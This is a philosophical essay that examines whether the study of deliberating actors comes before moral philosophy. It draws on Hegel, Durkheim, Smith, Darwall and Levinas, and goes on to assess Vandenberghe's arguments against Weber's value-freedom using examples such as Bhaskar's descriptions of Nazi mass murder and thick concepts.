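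The claim that moral philosophy presupposes actors who deliberate and evaluate is easy to confuse with the claim that the nature of those actors fixes what is moral, but the first can be true without the second. Traffic law, for example, presupposes drivers who can see, steer and brake. This rules out some laws, such as one requiring drivers to stop within a hundredth of a second of seeing a child, and it explains why other laws are useful. But nobody could work out from drivers' abilities whether to drive on the left, or how to balance the time saved by faster traffic against the deaths it would cause.

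Constitutivists think moral norms are not conventions like driving on the left, and they may be right. The example shows only that they need a further argument to get from the first claim to the second. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both advise Ines, and both assume that she can deliberate about their advice and judge her own desires. The utilitarian tells her to do whatever leads to the least suffering over the coming years, while the Kantian tells her not to use her patients merely as a means of pressuring the government. They might agree completely about how she makes up her mind and still disagree about whether she should strike.

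The nature of actors is relevant to their dispute, since neither of them can require something that no human being could do. Gewirth's first steps also draw attention to things that almost everybody needs whatever their purposes, such as food, health and freedom from force and deception. Anyone who already cares about other people can learn from these steps what to protect. The cleaning company's owner can also learn from them that, on their present wages, his staff cannot afford to be ill and have little control over how they live. But he could accept all of this as a description of what they need in order to act, and still pay them the same without contradicting himself.

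## The case that other people and institutions come before the actor

Gewirth and Korsgaard both begin with a single actor and get stuck when they try to move from that actor to other people. Many philosophers and sociologists think this is the wrong place to begin, because an actor depends on other people or institutions from the outset. If they are right, it is hard to see how the study of action could come before the study of what people owe each other.

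However, "the actor depends on other people" can mean two things. The first is that people become actors with the help of others. Ines would never have learned to deliberate if adults had not talked to her when she was small and asked her why she had hit her brother. But this does not tell us what an actor is. People also learn to count from others, and an account of the number seven does not have to mention teachers. The second, more serious claim is that the norms an actor follows, or even her standing as an actor, *consist* in relations with others.

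### Duties that come with a position

Kant thought that people can test a rule by asking whether everyone could act on it. Suppose a man is looking after money that nobody else knows about for a friend who has died. Kant argues that he may not keep it, because if everyone denied having such deposits, nobody would make them. Hegel replied that a world without deposits contains no contradiction, so Kant's test rules out keeping the money only if we already assume that there ought to be property and deposits. Ganzinger, in *Moral Law, Conscience and Reconciliation*, counts this emptiness as one of three targets of Hegel's charge of formalism against Kant's ethics, and notes that scholars still disagree about how damaging the charge is. A Kantian can answer that the man's own plan relies on the practice of deposits, since he has the money only because his friend trusted him. That is a good answer,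 but it means that the practice had to exist before he could form his plan.

In the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), Hegel says that the content of people's duties comes from ethical life, which includes the family, the economy, the law and the state. He thinks it is easy to tell what someone must do in an ethical community, because he only has to follow the well-known rules of his own situation. Ines does not need a theory to know that a nurse checks the dose before giving the drug. Hegel even thinks that such duties free people from their impulses and from brooding endlessly on what might be good without doing anything definite. He reserves "virtue" in the strict sense for exceptional circumstances and genuine clashes between obligations, and adds that people who like to feel special readily invent clashes. Ines's clash is genuine, since her duties to her patients and to her colleagues both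 come with her position, so she cannot decide whether to strike by following the rules of that position.

Hegel explicitly concludes that the ethical order comes before individuals. He says we can study ethical life only by starting from the ethical order as a whole or "atomistically" from single individuals, and that the second approach produces only a heap of individuals side by side. He compares the ethical order to a substance and individuals to its accidents, the features that a thing can gain or lose, as a table can change colour. In his view, the order is permanent, and whether a particular individual exists makes no difference to it. If this is right, an account of what makes a duty a duty has to start with institutions.

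Yet Hegel relies on the actor too. Earlier in the same book, he says that people are responsible only for what they knew they were doing, so Oedipus, who killed his father unknowingly, is not a parricide, and children are hardly responsible for their actions. This is close to premise 2. *Hegel's theory of moral action* argues that his account of action, and not only his disagreement with Kant, leads him from individual morality to ethical life. The order of his chapters doesn't settle which ideas depend on which. Hegel discusses civil society, the sphere of markets and private interests, before the state, although he says that it developed later and presupposes the state. One could therefore study action first, as he does, and still hold that ethical life comes first in explanation.

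Bad institutions make it harder to put ethical life first. The well-known rules of Huckleberry Finn's situation required him to report Jim. Hegel need not accept that Huck ought to have done so, because he defines ethical life as freedom made real in laws and institutions, and he remarks that a slave can have no duties. But then an institution's rules bind people only if the institution meets a standard, namely the freedom of people who know and will what they do. Hegel therefore needs the idea of an actor to tell which institutions are ethical, even though he also needs institutions to determine what the actor should do. This mutual dependence refutes the claim that the actor alone comes first in explanation, but it does not show that institutions come first.

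MacIntyre's *After Virtue* contains a shorter and more famous reversal, that a moral philosophy "characteristically presupposes a sociology". He argues that every moral philosophy includes some account of how actors relate to their reasons, intentions and actions, and assumes that people somewhere could live that way. He applies this to emotivism, the theory that moral judgements only express the speaker's feelings and try to change other people's. In a society where that was true, nobody could distinguish giving someone reasons from manipulating him. MacIntyre thinks we partly live in such a society, and that one of its typical figures is the modern manager, who takes ends as given and uses people to achieve them.

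MacIntyre's argument leaves the actor in place, since it starts from the fact that moral philosophers rely on an account of the actor. He adds that this account has to be socially possible, and that showing nobody could live by a moral philosophy would refute it. This test is useful, and sociologists are well placed to apply it. But a way of life can pass this test and still be bad, as emotivism's might.

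MacIntyre also makes a stronger claim about roles. If someone is a sea captain, it follows that he ought to do whatever a sea captain ought to do. MacIntyre takes this example from the logician A. N. Prior and thinks that people once understood "human being" in the same way, as a role with a purpose. If so, norms come from roles and not from deliberation. But it also follows that a burglar ought to do whatever a burglar ought to do, so somebody has to judge that a role is worth having before it can give anyone a duty.

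### Whether being an actor is itself a social status

Robert Pippin finds a more radical thesis in Hegel. According to a review of his *Hegel's Practical Philosophy*, he takes being an actor to mean being able to give other people reasons that justify what one has done. This ability is an "achieved social status", like being a citizen or a professor, and it exists only because people recognise each other as having it. However learned a castaway is, he cannot be a professor on an island with no university, so the comparison is not about upbringing. If being an actor is like that, nobody can understand what doing something for a reason is without first understanding a community in which people justify themselves to each other, and the actor loses conceptual priority as well.

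Jim is a good test of this view, because the law of Missouri treated him as property. In *Huckleberry Finn*, he overhears that his owner may sell him down the river to New Orleans, and runs away. Later he tells Huck how he planned his escape. If he went on foot, the dogs would track him. If he stole a boat, people would miss it and know where he had crossed. So he looked for a raft, which leaves no track. He reasoned back from an end to a first step, as Aristotle says people do when they deliberate. Jim also judges himself. He is still ashamed of once hitting his small daughter for ignoring him, before he realised that an illness had left her deaf.

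Pippin could reply that Jim's family and friends recognised him, even if the state did not, and that he learned to reason among them. This is surely true, but it makes his status much less like a professorship, since no institution gave it to him or could take it away. *Concrete Freedom and Other Problems* raises the related objection that Pippin's Hegel allows only institutions to validate practical reasons, and so denies legitimacy to anyone who acts on her own reasons against the existing order. That would include Jim, who had excellent reasons for running away that nobody in authority would have accepted.

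In *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984), the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti also treats a basic status, personhood, as something people achieve. He says Western philosophers usually pick out some feature, such as rationality or memory, and count anyone who has it as a person. In the African tradition he describes, people become persons gradually, as the community takes them in and they carry out their obligations to it, and they can fail. He points out that English speakers comfortably call a baby "it", and that an old person's funeral is far more elaborate than a small child's. He concludes that the reality of the community takes precedence over that of individual lives.

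Menkiti's persons are not the same as actors, however. If a young man neglects his parents, his elders may say that he is failing to become a person, and they will blame him for it. They could not reasonably blame him unless he could already understand his obligations and act on them, so he is an actor before he is a person in Menkiti's sense. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye objected to Menkiti on similar grounds. He argued that communities develop people's capacity for moral judgement but do not create it, and that individuals can use this capacity to criticise the community's own practices. Menkiti's account of personhood is compatible with premise 2. But if he is right that the young man's obligations come from the community, no theory of the young man's deliberation will explain why he has them.

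### Rules that bind before anyone deliberates

Émile Durkheim defended a similar claim about every society. Karsenti, in *Durkheim and the Moral Fact*, explains that in 1893 Durkheim defined moral facts as rules of conduct with a diffuse sanction, meaning that people in general, and not a court, react against anyone who breaks them. This sanction distinguishes moral rules from technical ones. If a nurse does not wash her hands, she may catch an infection, which is a direct result of what she did. Her colleagues also disapprove, but they do so because she has broken a rule, and nobody would mind her dirty hands if she were gardening. Durkheim also observed that penal codes usually state the punishment and not the duty, because everyone is supposed to know the duty already. So people have obligations that they never had to work out.

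Durkheim's French distinguishes two things that his translators have mostly called "morality". According to Halewood, *la morale* is the set of rules that holds a group together and is always social, while *moralité* is a person's moral character and attitude to those rules, and can be individual. Durkheim thought that an individual *morale*, a set of duties that would bind someone even if he were alone in the world, was an abstraction with no basis in reality. But he did not deny that individuals have a *moralité* of their own, though readers of the English versions might think he did.

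The distinction helps show where Durkheim disagrees with the argument for priority. Premise 2 is about *moralité*, or what someone must be like for others to advise or blame her, and Durkheim could accept it. But he would say that there is nothing to blame her *for* until a society has rules, and that the rules get their authority from society, not from her reasoning. He also thinks one can ask what *la morale* ought to be only after finding out what it is, so a moral philosopher should begin with sociology.

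Durkheim's account of authority has a weakness. He says a sorcerer has authority over those who believe in him, and that authority exists in minds and not in things. If society's authority is of the same kind, his account explains why people *feel* obliged, but not why someone who has stopped believing is still obliged. Halewood mentions a related worry, that Durkheim's explanation of the source of society's authority appears circular.

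Durkheim's follower Paul Fauconnet went further in *La Responsabilité* (1920), where he collected cases in which societies had punished infants, corpses, animals and objects. In 1386, for example, the authorities at Falaise in Normandy tried and executed a sow for killing a child. Fauconnet concluded that a crime creates a demand for punishment, and that society then looks for somebody or something to bear it. If he is right, premise 2 only describes a modern custom. But people now find the trial absurd because sows cannot understand that killing children is forbidden. Premise 2 is about whom people can properly hold responsible, and Fauconnet's cases show only whom they have held responsible.

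A follower of Durkheim might answer that "properly" just expresses the rules of our own society. But as Karsenti explains, Durkheim thought that revolt is more moral than conformity when the rules have lost touch with the ideal by which a society wants to live. Somebody then has to compare the rules with the ideal and judge that they fall short, which is a clear case of evaluation. Durkheim also thought that in modern societies this ideal is the individual person. He explained historically how people came to regard the individual as sacred, but that includes regarding the individual's ability to judge as sacred.

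Gorski (2015), in *Recovered Goods*, an unpublished conference paper, makes Durkheim still less of a threat by reading him as an Aristotelian. Gorski points out that Durkheim lectured on the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and that the first footnote of his first book quotes it on how fair exchange holds a city together. In *Suicide*, Durkheim argues that both too little and too much social regulation are harmful, which resembles Aristotle's view that each virtue lies between two vices. Durkheim also insisted that children learn morality by practice and habit, not by deducing it from a principle. The lectures prove little, since he gave them to prepare students for an exam, but the other parallels are real. Gorski thinks Durkheim mainly objected to Kant for looking for morality in a subject who exists before society.

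If Gorski is right, a society's rules should be judged by whether people flourish under them. Explaining why a rule is good would then require an account of what is good for human beings, not just an appeal to society's authority. Durkheim never worked out such an account. He tried to judge societies as healthy or sick by comparing them with what is normal for their type, but Gorski thinks the attempt failed. A practice can be normal in a society and still be bad, as slavery was in Aristotle's Athens.

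### Learning to judge oneself

Adam Smith starts on a smaller scale than Durkheim, with two people watching each other. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he imagines someone who has grown up in complete solitude. Smith thinks this person could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face, because he has never had a mirror. Other people become his mirror when he sees that they approve of some things he does and dislike others, and he begins to look at himself as they would. He then divides himself, as it were, into two people, one who acts and one who watches and judges.

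Vandenberghe emphasises that for Smith an action becomes moral when actors see and judge themselves through the eyes of others, and he traces the idea's influence on the sociologists Charles Horton Cooley and George Herbert Mead. Smith distinguishes the wish for praise from the wish to deserve it, so he does not mean that a moral person is one who worries about what the neighbours think, as Vandenberghe's summary alone might suggest. Smith discusses Jean Calas, an innocent merchant in Toulouse whom a court put to death in 1762 for murdering his son. Nearly everyone around Calas condemned him, but an impartial spectator who knew the facts would not have done so, and Smith thinks people should care about the judgement of this imagined spectator.

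Smith's story of the solitary man is about how people become able to evaluate themselves. Clara may have learned to call her own playing vulgar by hearing a teacher say it about other pianists, but she is still evaluating when she judges it now. Smith also thinks that what makes conduct proper is that an impartial and well-informed spectator could sympathise with the feelings behind it. On this theory, a man who screams at a waiter over cold soup is behaving badly because no such spectator could share his rage. This explains why his behaviour is bad by the spectator's response, not by his own deliberation.

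Smith therefore contradicts the view that a lone deliberator could be the source of moral standards. But his account still includes an evaluating actor, since a spectator who approves and disapproves is evaluating. He separates the roles of judging and acting, then assigns both to the same person. The argument faces a harder problem because Smith's spectator has to be impartial. If impartiality is already a moral ideal, then Smith has used a morally improved observer to explain propriety, and the theory of evaluation no longer comes before moral philosophy.

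### What another person can demand

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall compares two reasons you could give someone to get off your foot. You could tell him that you are in pain and that he is well placed to stop it, but the same reason would apply to a passer-by who could push him off. Or you could demand that he get off because it is your foot. This reason depends on your authority to make the demand and on his being answerable to you. Darwall argues that claim, authority, accountability and this kind of reason form a circle, in which each can be explained by the others but not by anything outside it, such as facts about which outcomes would be good.

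Darwall thinks that moral obligation involves claims people make on each other, and that no one can arrive at it by deliberating alone. Someone could reason flawlessly about how to bring about good outcomes without regarding anyone as entitled to demand anything of him. This plausibly explains where Gewirth and Korsgaard went wrong, since on his view claims arise only between people who address each other. If Darwall is right, the theory of individual deliberation cannot explain or justify obligation.

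Darwall still supports premise 2. To demand something of a person, rather than just push him, you have to assume that he can understand the demand and act on it because it is justified. That is why people make demands of a man standing on their foot but not of a fallen branch. Darwall also has a reply to the burglar. Most burglars would protest if the dealer who bought the silver cheated them, and anyone who protests like this is already treating people as answerable to each other. But a burglar who never made such complaints, and just took what he could and ran, would not be contradicting himself.

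Emmanuel Levinas thought that the other person's claim comes even earlier. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), he describes someone meeting another person face to face. Before she has decided anything, the other's defenceless face forbids her to kill him. She has not agreed to this, and it does not depend on what he owes her in return. Levinas therefore calls ethics "first philosophy", a term he takes from Aristotle, and says that responsibility comes before freedom. Of the philosophers discussed here, he contradicts Vandenberghe's sentence most directly.

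Levinas supports this by describing an experience that many people will recognise, not by inferring it from premises. If a patient cries out as Ines walks past, she already takes him to have a claim on her by the time she asks whether she can spare five minutes. She doesn't first establish that pain is bad and then infer that she should stop. But "responsible" here is meant in the sense in which parents are responsible for a newborn before they have done anything right or wrong. It does not mean "open to blame", whereas premise 2 concerns people who have acted or are about to. Levinas also finds a place for deliberation, since he says that there is always a third person who has claims too, so one has to compare and weigh. Ines has to do that every day with the twenty-eight patients on her ward.

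In a footnote, Vandenberghe complains that most phenomenological accounts of love and compassion have religious overtones, especially those of Jewish thinkers such as Levinas, and says he prefers to think of love between two people without God as an intermediary. But Levinas's description of people as answerable before they have chosen anything does not obviously depend on the theology that Vandenberghe sets aside.

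### Babies and other animals

Moral philosophers also write about beings who can neither take advice nor deserve blame, whom they often call "moral patients". For example, surgeons once operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic. The babies were not actors, but the surgeons wronged them. Moral philosophy is about such beings, although it is addressed to actors like the surgeons.

This shows that the argument leaves something out, though it does not refute premise 2, which is only about who can be the subject of advice and judgement. To explain why those operations were wrong, we have to mention both the surgeons, who could have done otherwise, and the pain, which a baby can feel without deliberating or evaluating. Jeremy Bentham made this point about animals in 1789, when he wrote that the question is not whether they can reason or talk but whether they can suffer. If moral philosophy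 presupposes actors, it equally presupposes beings for whom things can go well or badly, so the study of what is good and bad for them has as strong a claim to come first as the study of deliberation. It may even cover more cases, since a fawn that burns in a forest fire suffers something terrible although no actor was involved.

Kant held that people have no duties *to* animals but ought not to be cruel to them, because cruelty dulls the sympathy people need in dealing with each other. This explanation looks only at the actor, and it gets the reason wrong. If a man found that he was gentler with his children on days when he had kicked the dog, Kant's reason would count in favour of kicking it, even though the dog would be in just as much pain.

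Philosophers who start from relationships can also have trouble accounting for those who cannot deliberate. A baby cannot hold anyone accountable, so Darwall has to say that others make demands on its behalf. Menkiti does not count it as a person yet. Levinas seems more promising, because for him we are responsible to anyone with a face, whether or not they can argue. But when an interviewer asked him about animals, he said he did not know whether a snake has a face. MacIntyre addressed the problem more directly in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), where he criticised moral philosophers, including himself, for writing as if people were always healthy adults. Everyone starts life unable to deliberate, and many people end it that way. The actor whom moral philosophers address has therefore needed the kind of care they advise her to give, and she will probably need it again.

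### Whether Vandenberghe can keep Hegel and Smith

Vandenberghe draws on several of these writers, taking the third part of his definition of practical philosophy from Hegel and his account of living with and for others from Smith. He reports with approval Hegel's criticism that Kantian morality needs institutions and habits to support it, and adds that human rights have since gained such support, as people now take to the streets when someone violates them. He even puts MacIntyre's remark that moral philosophy presupposes a sociology at the head of the article in which he says practical philosophy comes first.

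That last combination makes more sense given that Vandenberghe counts sociology as part of practical philosophy in the wide sense. If moral philosophers presuppose both an actor and a society in which she could exist, they rely on two parts of practical philosophy. He also sides with Marcel Mauss against Durkheim in saying that institutions last only because people keep them going in everyday life, and he rejects Hegel's story of history as the progress of Spirit. He sees norms as both a condition of action and a result of it. This isn't circular if it describes a process in time, as when people inherit a language, change it a little and pass it on.

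Vandenberghe's position becomes unstable when he says that norms *define* actions. He writes that a normative horizon surrounds every action and supplies the principles, ends and values that make it what it is. If so, by Peacocke's test the actor cannot come before norms in explanation, because an account of what she is doing has to mention them. Vandenberghe could reply that these norms need not be moral. Raising an arm counts as voting only because there are rules about voting, and someone can know those rules without having a view on whether the vote was fair. A theory of action might therefore need a good deal of sociology but no ethics. This reply works for votes, deposits and queues, but it does not help if Darwall or Levinas is right, because the relations they describe already include what people owe each other.

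Custom also gives the owner of the cleaning company a new defence. He can say that he pays the going rate, treats his staff as every other firm does, and follows the well-known rules of his situation. A sociologist who had learned only from Hegel that duties come with positions would find it hard to answer him, because she needs to judge the rules as well as describe them. Vandenberghe calls the outlook that most sociologists share "liberal communitarianism" and admits that they sometimes lean towards community and identity, and sometimes towards autonomy and justice. In practice, they can appeal to community when people are isolated and to autonomy when custom is oppressive. But the owner is entitled to ask why autonomy should take precedence in his case. The sociologist cannot use Hegel's institutions or Smith's spectator to answer him unless she has already judged which institutions deserve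 support, or what an impartial person would find unfair about the going rate.

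## Value-freedom and the claim that description already evaluates

A sociologist who tells the owner of the cleaning company that the going rate is unfair is making a judgement, and Max Weber thought that no social science could supply it. She could find out how the cleaners live on their wages and what a rise would cost, but the owner had to decide for himself whether he ought to pay it. If she wanted to press him, she should do so as a citizen. Vandenberghe sees this doctrine as a tremendous obstacle to the moral sociology he wants, and he spends a section of his 2015 article arguing against it. His boldest argument is that nobody can even describe what people do without evaluating it, so the sociologist would already be judging the owner when she described what he does.

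### What Weber asked of social scientists

Weber's demand is narrower than the name "value-freedom" suggests. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), he asks researchers to separate the facts they have established from their own view of whether those facts are satisfactory. Those facts include other people's evaluations. For example, a survey could refute the factual claim that most of the cleaners think their pay is unfair, but not the value judgement that it is unfair.

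Weber treated whether professors should air their political views in lectures as a separate question. He thought they shouldn't, because students had to attend to advance their careers and could not answer back, but he said this was a question of university policy that no science could settle. Nor did he side with respectable opinion. When a leading jurist said he would not accept an anarchist as a teacher of law, Weber replied that someone who doubts the validity of all law may notice problems that everyone else takes for granted.

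Weber also thought that values properly guide the choice of what to study, which he called value relevance, a term from the philosopher Heinrich Rickert. Nobody can investigate everything, so social scientists pick out what matters from some point of view. In *The Role of Values in the Selection and Formulation of Scientific Problems*, Esmaili and Fazlali Dastjerdi recently reconstructed this part of his thinking, with killings within families as their case. They connect value relevance with his ideas about vocation and personal responsibility, which earlier interpreters had mostly left aside. A researcher studying such killings who cares about women's safety might ask how many victims had gone to the police, while one interested in religion might ask what the killers believed about honour. Their values lead them to different questions, but each can check the other's answers.

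The people whom sociologists study act on values too, and in *Economy and Society* (1922) Weber distinguished two ways of doing so rationally. Someone who is instrumentally rational weighs ends, means and side effects against each other, as Karl does when he works out whether a strike is worthwhile. Someone who is value-rational acts because he believes the act is right or sacred in itself, whatever its chances of success. Weber's example in the 1917 essay is the revolutionary syndicalist, a trade unionist who believes in the general strike. An economist can prove to him that the strike will fail and will provoke a reaction that leaves the workers weaker. Weber says this does not refute the syndicalist if he is consistent, because he is striking to keep a conviction alive in himself and others. A researcher who called his action pointless would therefore misunderstand it.

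Weber still thought that scientists could say a good deal about values, as he explains in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904). Suppose a union wants a legal minimum wage for cleaners. An economist can say whether the law would raise their incomes, and so whether it is a suitable means. She can estimate its other effects, such as shorter hours or higher cleaning prices, so that its supporters know what they would be giving up. She can also test their position for consistency. If they argue that anyone who works full-time should be able to support a child, she can point out that the same principle applies to the self-employed window cleaner, whom their law leaves out. They may not have realised that they held this principle, since Weber thought people were often mistaken about their own values as well as their opponents'. But she can't tell them whether to keep it, because,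 as Weber writes, "an empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do".

Weber did not require researchers to keep quiet about their values in print. He allowed an author to state a fact in the main clause and a value judgement in the subordinate clause, as long as the author did not deceive readers about the difference. He most detested the abuse of "letting the facts speak for themselves", in which a speaker who seems to have no opinion arranges the facts so that only one opinion is possible.

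### Science, perception and hidden values

Vandenberghe concedes that a pacifist should be able to teach a course on violence, and an agnostic to study Calvinists. He admires *The Protestant Ethic*, in which Weber traced the influence of Calvinist morality on early capitalism, and thinks Weber's practice was exemplary even though his theory of it was wrong.

Vandenberghe's general complaint, taken from the sociologist Andrew Sayer, is that Weber expelled values from science and reason from values. He says that Weber treats values like colours or flavours, and nobody can argue that green is better than blue. This is a fair objection to some of what Weber wrote about the eternal struggle between gods. But Weber said that his rule for the social sciences did not depend on his theory of values, and his comparison with astronomy shows why. A historian can explain how Chinese astronomers reached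 their results and how they used them, but this will not show whether the results were correct. There are truths about the planets, but studying the history of astronomy is the wrong way to look for them. Similarly, there could be truths about fair wages, and good arguments for them, that no study of people's opinions about wages would reveal.

Hammersley (2017), in *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, defends Weber along the same lines. He thinks Weber was wrong to say that reason cannot decide between values, unless "reason" means strict proof from premises beyond all doubt. He still holds that sociologists have no special expertise in making such decisions.

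Vandenberghe then offers three more specific arguments. He takes the first from critical theorists such as Max Horkheimer and Herbert Marcuse, who held that supposedly neutral science already serves particular values. In their view, scientists present nature and society as things to predict and control. Governments and firms destroy older ways of life when they apply the results, and the neutral language hides this. Vandenberghe quotes the sociologist Alvin Gouldner's remark that a scientist who says he seeks truth for its own sake is swearing allegiance to a flag without naming the country it represents.

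Much of this could be true without affecting Weber's rule. Suppose the cleaning company pays for a study of why its staff leave, and nobody pays for a study of what they go without to stay. The first study serves the owner, but its results may be accurate, and the cleaners' union could use them too. Hammersley grants that researchers who work for governments and companies tend to adopt some points of view and neglect others, and that Weber had no very good account of how to choose among them. But this bias lies in the choice of questions, and the remedy is to ask the neglected ones as well. A critical theorist who wants to prove that science serves domination also needs evidence that would convince someone who hoped it did not.

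The second argument comes from phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. Following Max Scheler, Vandenberghe says there is no perception (*Wahrnehmung*) without the taking-in of value (*Wertnehmung*). People perceive things as having value from the start, rather than registering neutral shapes and then deciding how they feel about them. A cleaner, for example, sees a spill as something to wipe up. Vandenberghe adds, following Axel Honneth, that knowing other people depends on first recognising them, which means responding to them as beings who matter.

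This is persuasive as a description of ordinary experience, and it suggests that researchers have to work at neutrality. Weber already said that separating facts from evaluations was difficult. But the way a person first perceives something need not determine what she reports. A doctor who recoils from a wound can measure it a moment later. Recognition in Honneth's sense also does not lead to any particular moral judgement. A torturer too has to perceive his victim as someone in pain, or he would not know whether he was succeeding.

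### Whether naming an action means judging it

Vandenberghe's third argument is the most important for the study of action. He takes it from followers of Wittgenstein, such as Peter Winch and A. R. Louch, and from ethnomethodologists, who are sociologists who study how people make sense of everyday situations. He argues that we identify something as a promise or a threat by judging it, rather than by describing it first and judging it afterwards, because a promise is a kind of performance that can succeed or fail.

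Using a norm to classify an act is different from approving of the act or the norm. Nobody can recognise a promise without knowing the rules of promising. But if a gangster promises to break a witness's legs for a fee, an observer can recognise this as a promise, and even as one that satisfies all the usual conditions, while thinking that the gangster ought not to keep it.

Weber illustrated this difference with arithmetic. A statistician who counts the mistakes in people's calculations relies on the multiplication table in her own sums. She also treats it as a standard that those people learned at school and sometimes fail to meet. If she were studying a group whose accepted method gave wrong answers, she would have to count their mistakes by that method. A sociologist can likewise use a group's standards to say that someone has broken a promise, jumped a queue or insulted his host, without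 adopting those standards herself.

The same applies to judgements of success. Momdzhyan (2021), in *Max Weber on the Objectivity of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that a science free from value judgements can still objectively assess institutions that have a purpose of their own. Anyone who knows what fire brigades are for can establish that one which regularly arrives too late is a bad one. But such an assessment accepts the purpose as given. The German firm that built the crematoria at Auschwitz worked on ovens that could burn more bodies in a day, and an engineer could say objectively whether a new design was better at this. Vandenberghe needs a stronger kind of evaluation, which would judge the purpose itself and condemn the ovens because they served it.

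### Berlin's descriptions of Nazi mass murder

Vandenberghe finds his strongest example in the philosopher Roy Bhaskar, who credits it to Isaiah Berlin. He compares two statements, that thousands of people died in Nazi concentration camps and that thousands were systematically exterminated there. Both are true, he says, but the second is more evaluative and is also the better description. A researcher who avoided evaluation would therefore describe the facts less well. (Both statements understate the facts, because the victims numbered in the millions.)

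Bhaskar's own version, in *The Possibility of Naturalism* (1979), has four statements: "the country was depopulated", "millions of people died", "millions of people were killed" and "millions of people were massacred". The first would be true if everyone had emigrated. The second excludes that but would be true of an epidemic. The third means that somebody caused the deaths, but it would also be true of soldiers killed in battle. "Massacred" adds that the killers slaughtered large numbers of people who could not defend themselves. "Systematically exterminated" would add that the killers followed a plan to leave nobody alive. Each description rules out possibilities that the one before it left open, so each gives more information about what happened.

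Readers' horror grows as a description gives them more information, so the evaluation can seem to be what improves the description. But someone can accept the description and reverse the evaluation. In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler spoke to a meeting of SS officers in Posen about the extermination of the Jewish people and called it a glorious page in their history that nobody would ever write. He and his victims could have agreed that the SS was systematically exterminating Jews, but they disagreed about whether this was an atrocity. So a person can use the more accurate description without making the right evaluation, and can even use it to boast.

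A description can also be more evaluative without being more informative. "Something unspeakably evil happened in the camps" is a stronger condemnation than "millions of people were killed", but a reader who knew nothing else would learn less from it. If evaluation made descriptions better, the first sentence should be among the best. The statement about extermination is therefore better because it gives more information about what the killers did and intended.

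Weber's rule gives a historian no reason to prefer the weaker statement. A historian who wrote only that people "died" in the camps would leave out facts he knew and lead readers to think of typhus. He might well be trying to protect the perpetrators' reputation, and then a value would have distorted his account. Vandenberghe is right that some bland descriptions are immoral as well as inadequate, but they are inadequate because they leave out what the killers did.

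His example does show that a historian needs some sense of what matters to choose which facts to include. An account of Auschwitz can leave out the colour of the guards' gloves. Historians mention the killers' intention and the victims' defencelessness because these affect how people judge a killing. Values guide this selection of facts, as Weber said they always do, but someone who thought the murders justified would need to know the same facts to defend that view.

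### Thick concepts

A defender of Vandenberghe could say that "exterminate" is the wrong kind of word for the test. Words such as "cruel", "brave" and "humiliate" are harder to separate into a fact and an opinion about it. Bernard Williams called the concepts they express "thick" because they describe and evaluate at once. "Wrong" is thin, since it condemns an act but barely describes it.

The philosopher John McDowell argued that someone who did not grasp the evaluative point of a concept like "cruel" would have no idea how to apply it to new cases, because the cases have nothing else in common. If we instead define "cruel" as a neutral description plus disapproval, perhaps "causes suffering on purpose, and that's bad", we can keep finding exceptions. Physiotherapists sometimes cause pain on purpose without being cruel, and a man who forgets his dog on a hot balcony for the third time may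 be cruel without intending any harm. If McDowell is right, a sociologist has to understand what people object to in cruelty before she can apply the word as they do.

She still does not have to object to it herself. In the American South before the civil rights movement, many white people called a black man "uppity" if he looked them in the eye, dressed too well or expected to be served in turn. These acts have little in common except from the point of view of somebody who thinks that black people owe him deference. A historian can learn that point of view well enough to predict whom the neighbours will call uppity next, while finding it contemptible. Williams himself allowed that an insightful observer can follow how people use such a concept without sharing their values. McDowell's argument therefore shows that the historian has to understand an evaluation, and perhaps imagine making it,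 but not that she has to make it.

The question is harder when she writes in her own voice. Hilary Putnam pointed out that historians write sentences such as "the cruelties of the regime provoked a number of rebellions", in which "cruelties" helps to explain what happened. A strict Weberian could replace it with "acts that the population regarded as cruel". But perhaps people regarded the regime as cruel because it was, and a historian who refused to say so would leave their belief unexplained. She could describe the floggings and the confiscated grain, and let readers supply the word. That would usually be better history, because it would give the evidence for "cruel" along with the explanation. But it is longer, and a historian who calls a flogging cruel misleads nobody, since practically every reader shares the standard.

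The danger is greater when readers don't share it. Hammersley discusses "poverty", which a researcher can define as lacking food and shelter or as having much less than other people. The choice depends partly on values, and it can change the count of poor people in a country by millions. He recommends that researchers work out the results under each definition and not present any one definition as the only valid one. The sociologist who studies the cleaning company could treat "exploitation" in the same way. On some definitions it means only that the owner makes a profit from other people's labour, which he would readily admit. On others it means that he takes unfair advantage of them, and he would not have to accept that description.

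### Understanding someone's reasons

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas connects understanding with evaluation by a different argument. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), in a passage Vandenberghe quotes, he says we understand an utterance only if we know what would make it acceptable. When someone gives reasons for what she did, we have to see how they count as reasons, and Habermas thinks this already involves assessing them.

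Suppose a sociologist asks Ines why she joined the strike, and Ines answers that three nurses cannot safely look after twenty-eight patients. To understand her, the sociologist has to see how the number of nurses bears on safety, and how safety bears on striking. If Ines had said she joined because twenty-eight is an even number, the sociologist would recognise every word but not understand the answer. In that sense, the sociologist cannot record reasons as she might record heights and weights.

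But the sociologist might be assessing several things. To understand Ines, she only has to see that staffing is *relevant* to the decision. She might also ask whether it is *true* that three nurses are too few, and whether that makes striking *right*. But she could know from other research that three nurses are enough on that ward, or have no opinion about nurses' strikes, and understand Ines's reason just as well. Habermas says that an interpreter must respond to reasons by accepting them, rejecting them or suspending judgement, and a sociologist who suspends judgement about whether Ines should have gone on strike is doing what Weber recommended.

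Weber came close to discussing this argument. He observed that people find it especially easy to understand a calculation they think is correct, but can also understand a mistaken one. To understand a general's blunder, a historian imagines what a perfectly informed commander would have done, then looks for where the real one went wrong. So Weber agreed that interpreters often have to assess reasoning, at least for its logic and its facts. But he thought the correct version served only as a standard of comparison, and that for some purposes an incorrect one would serve just as well.

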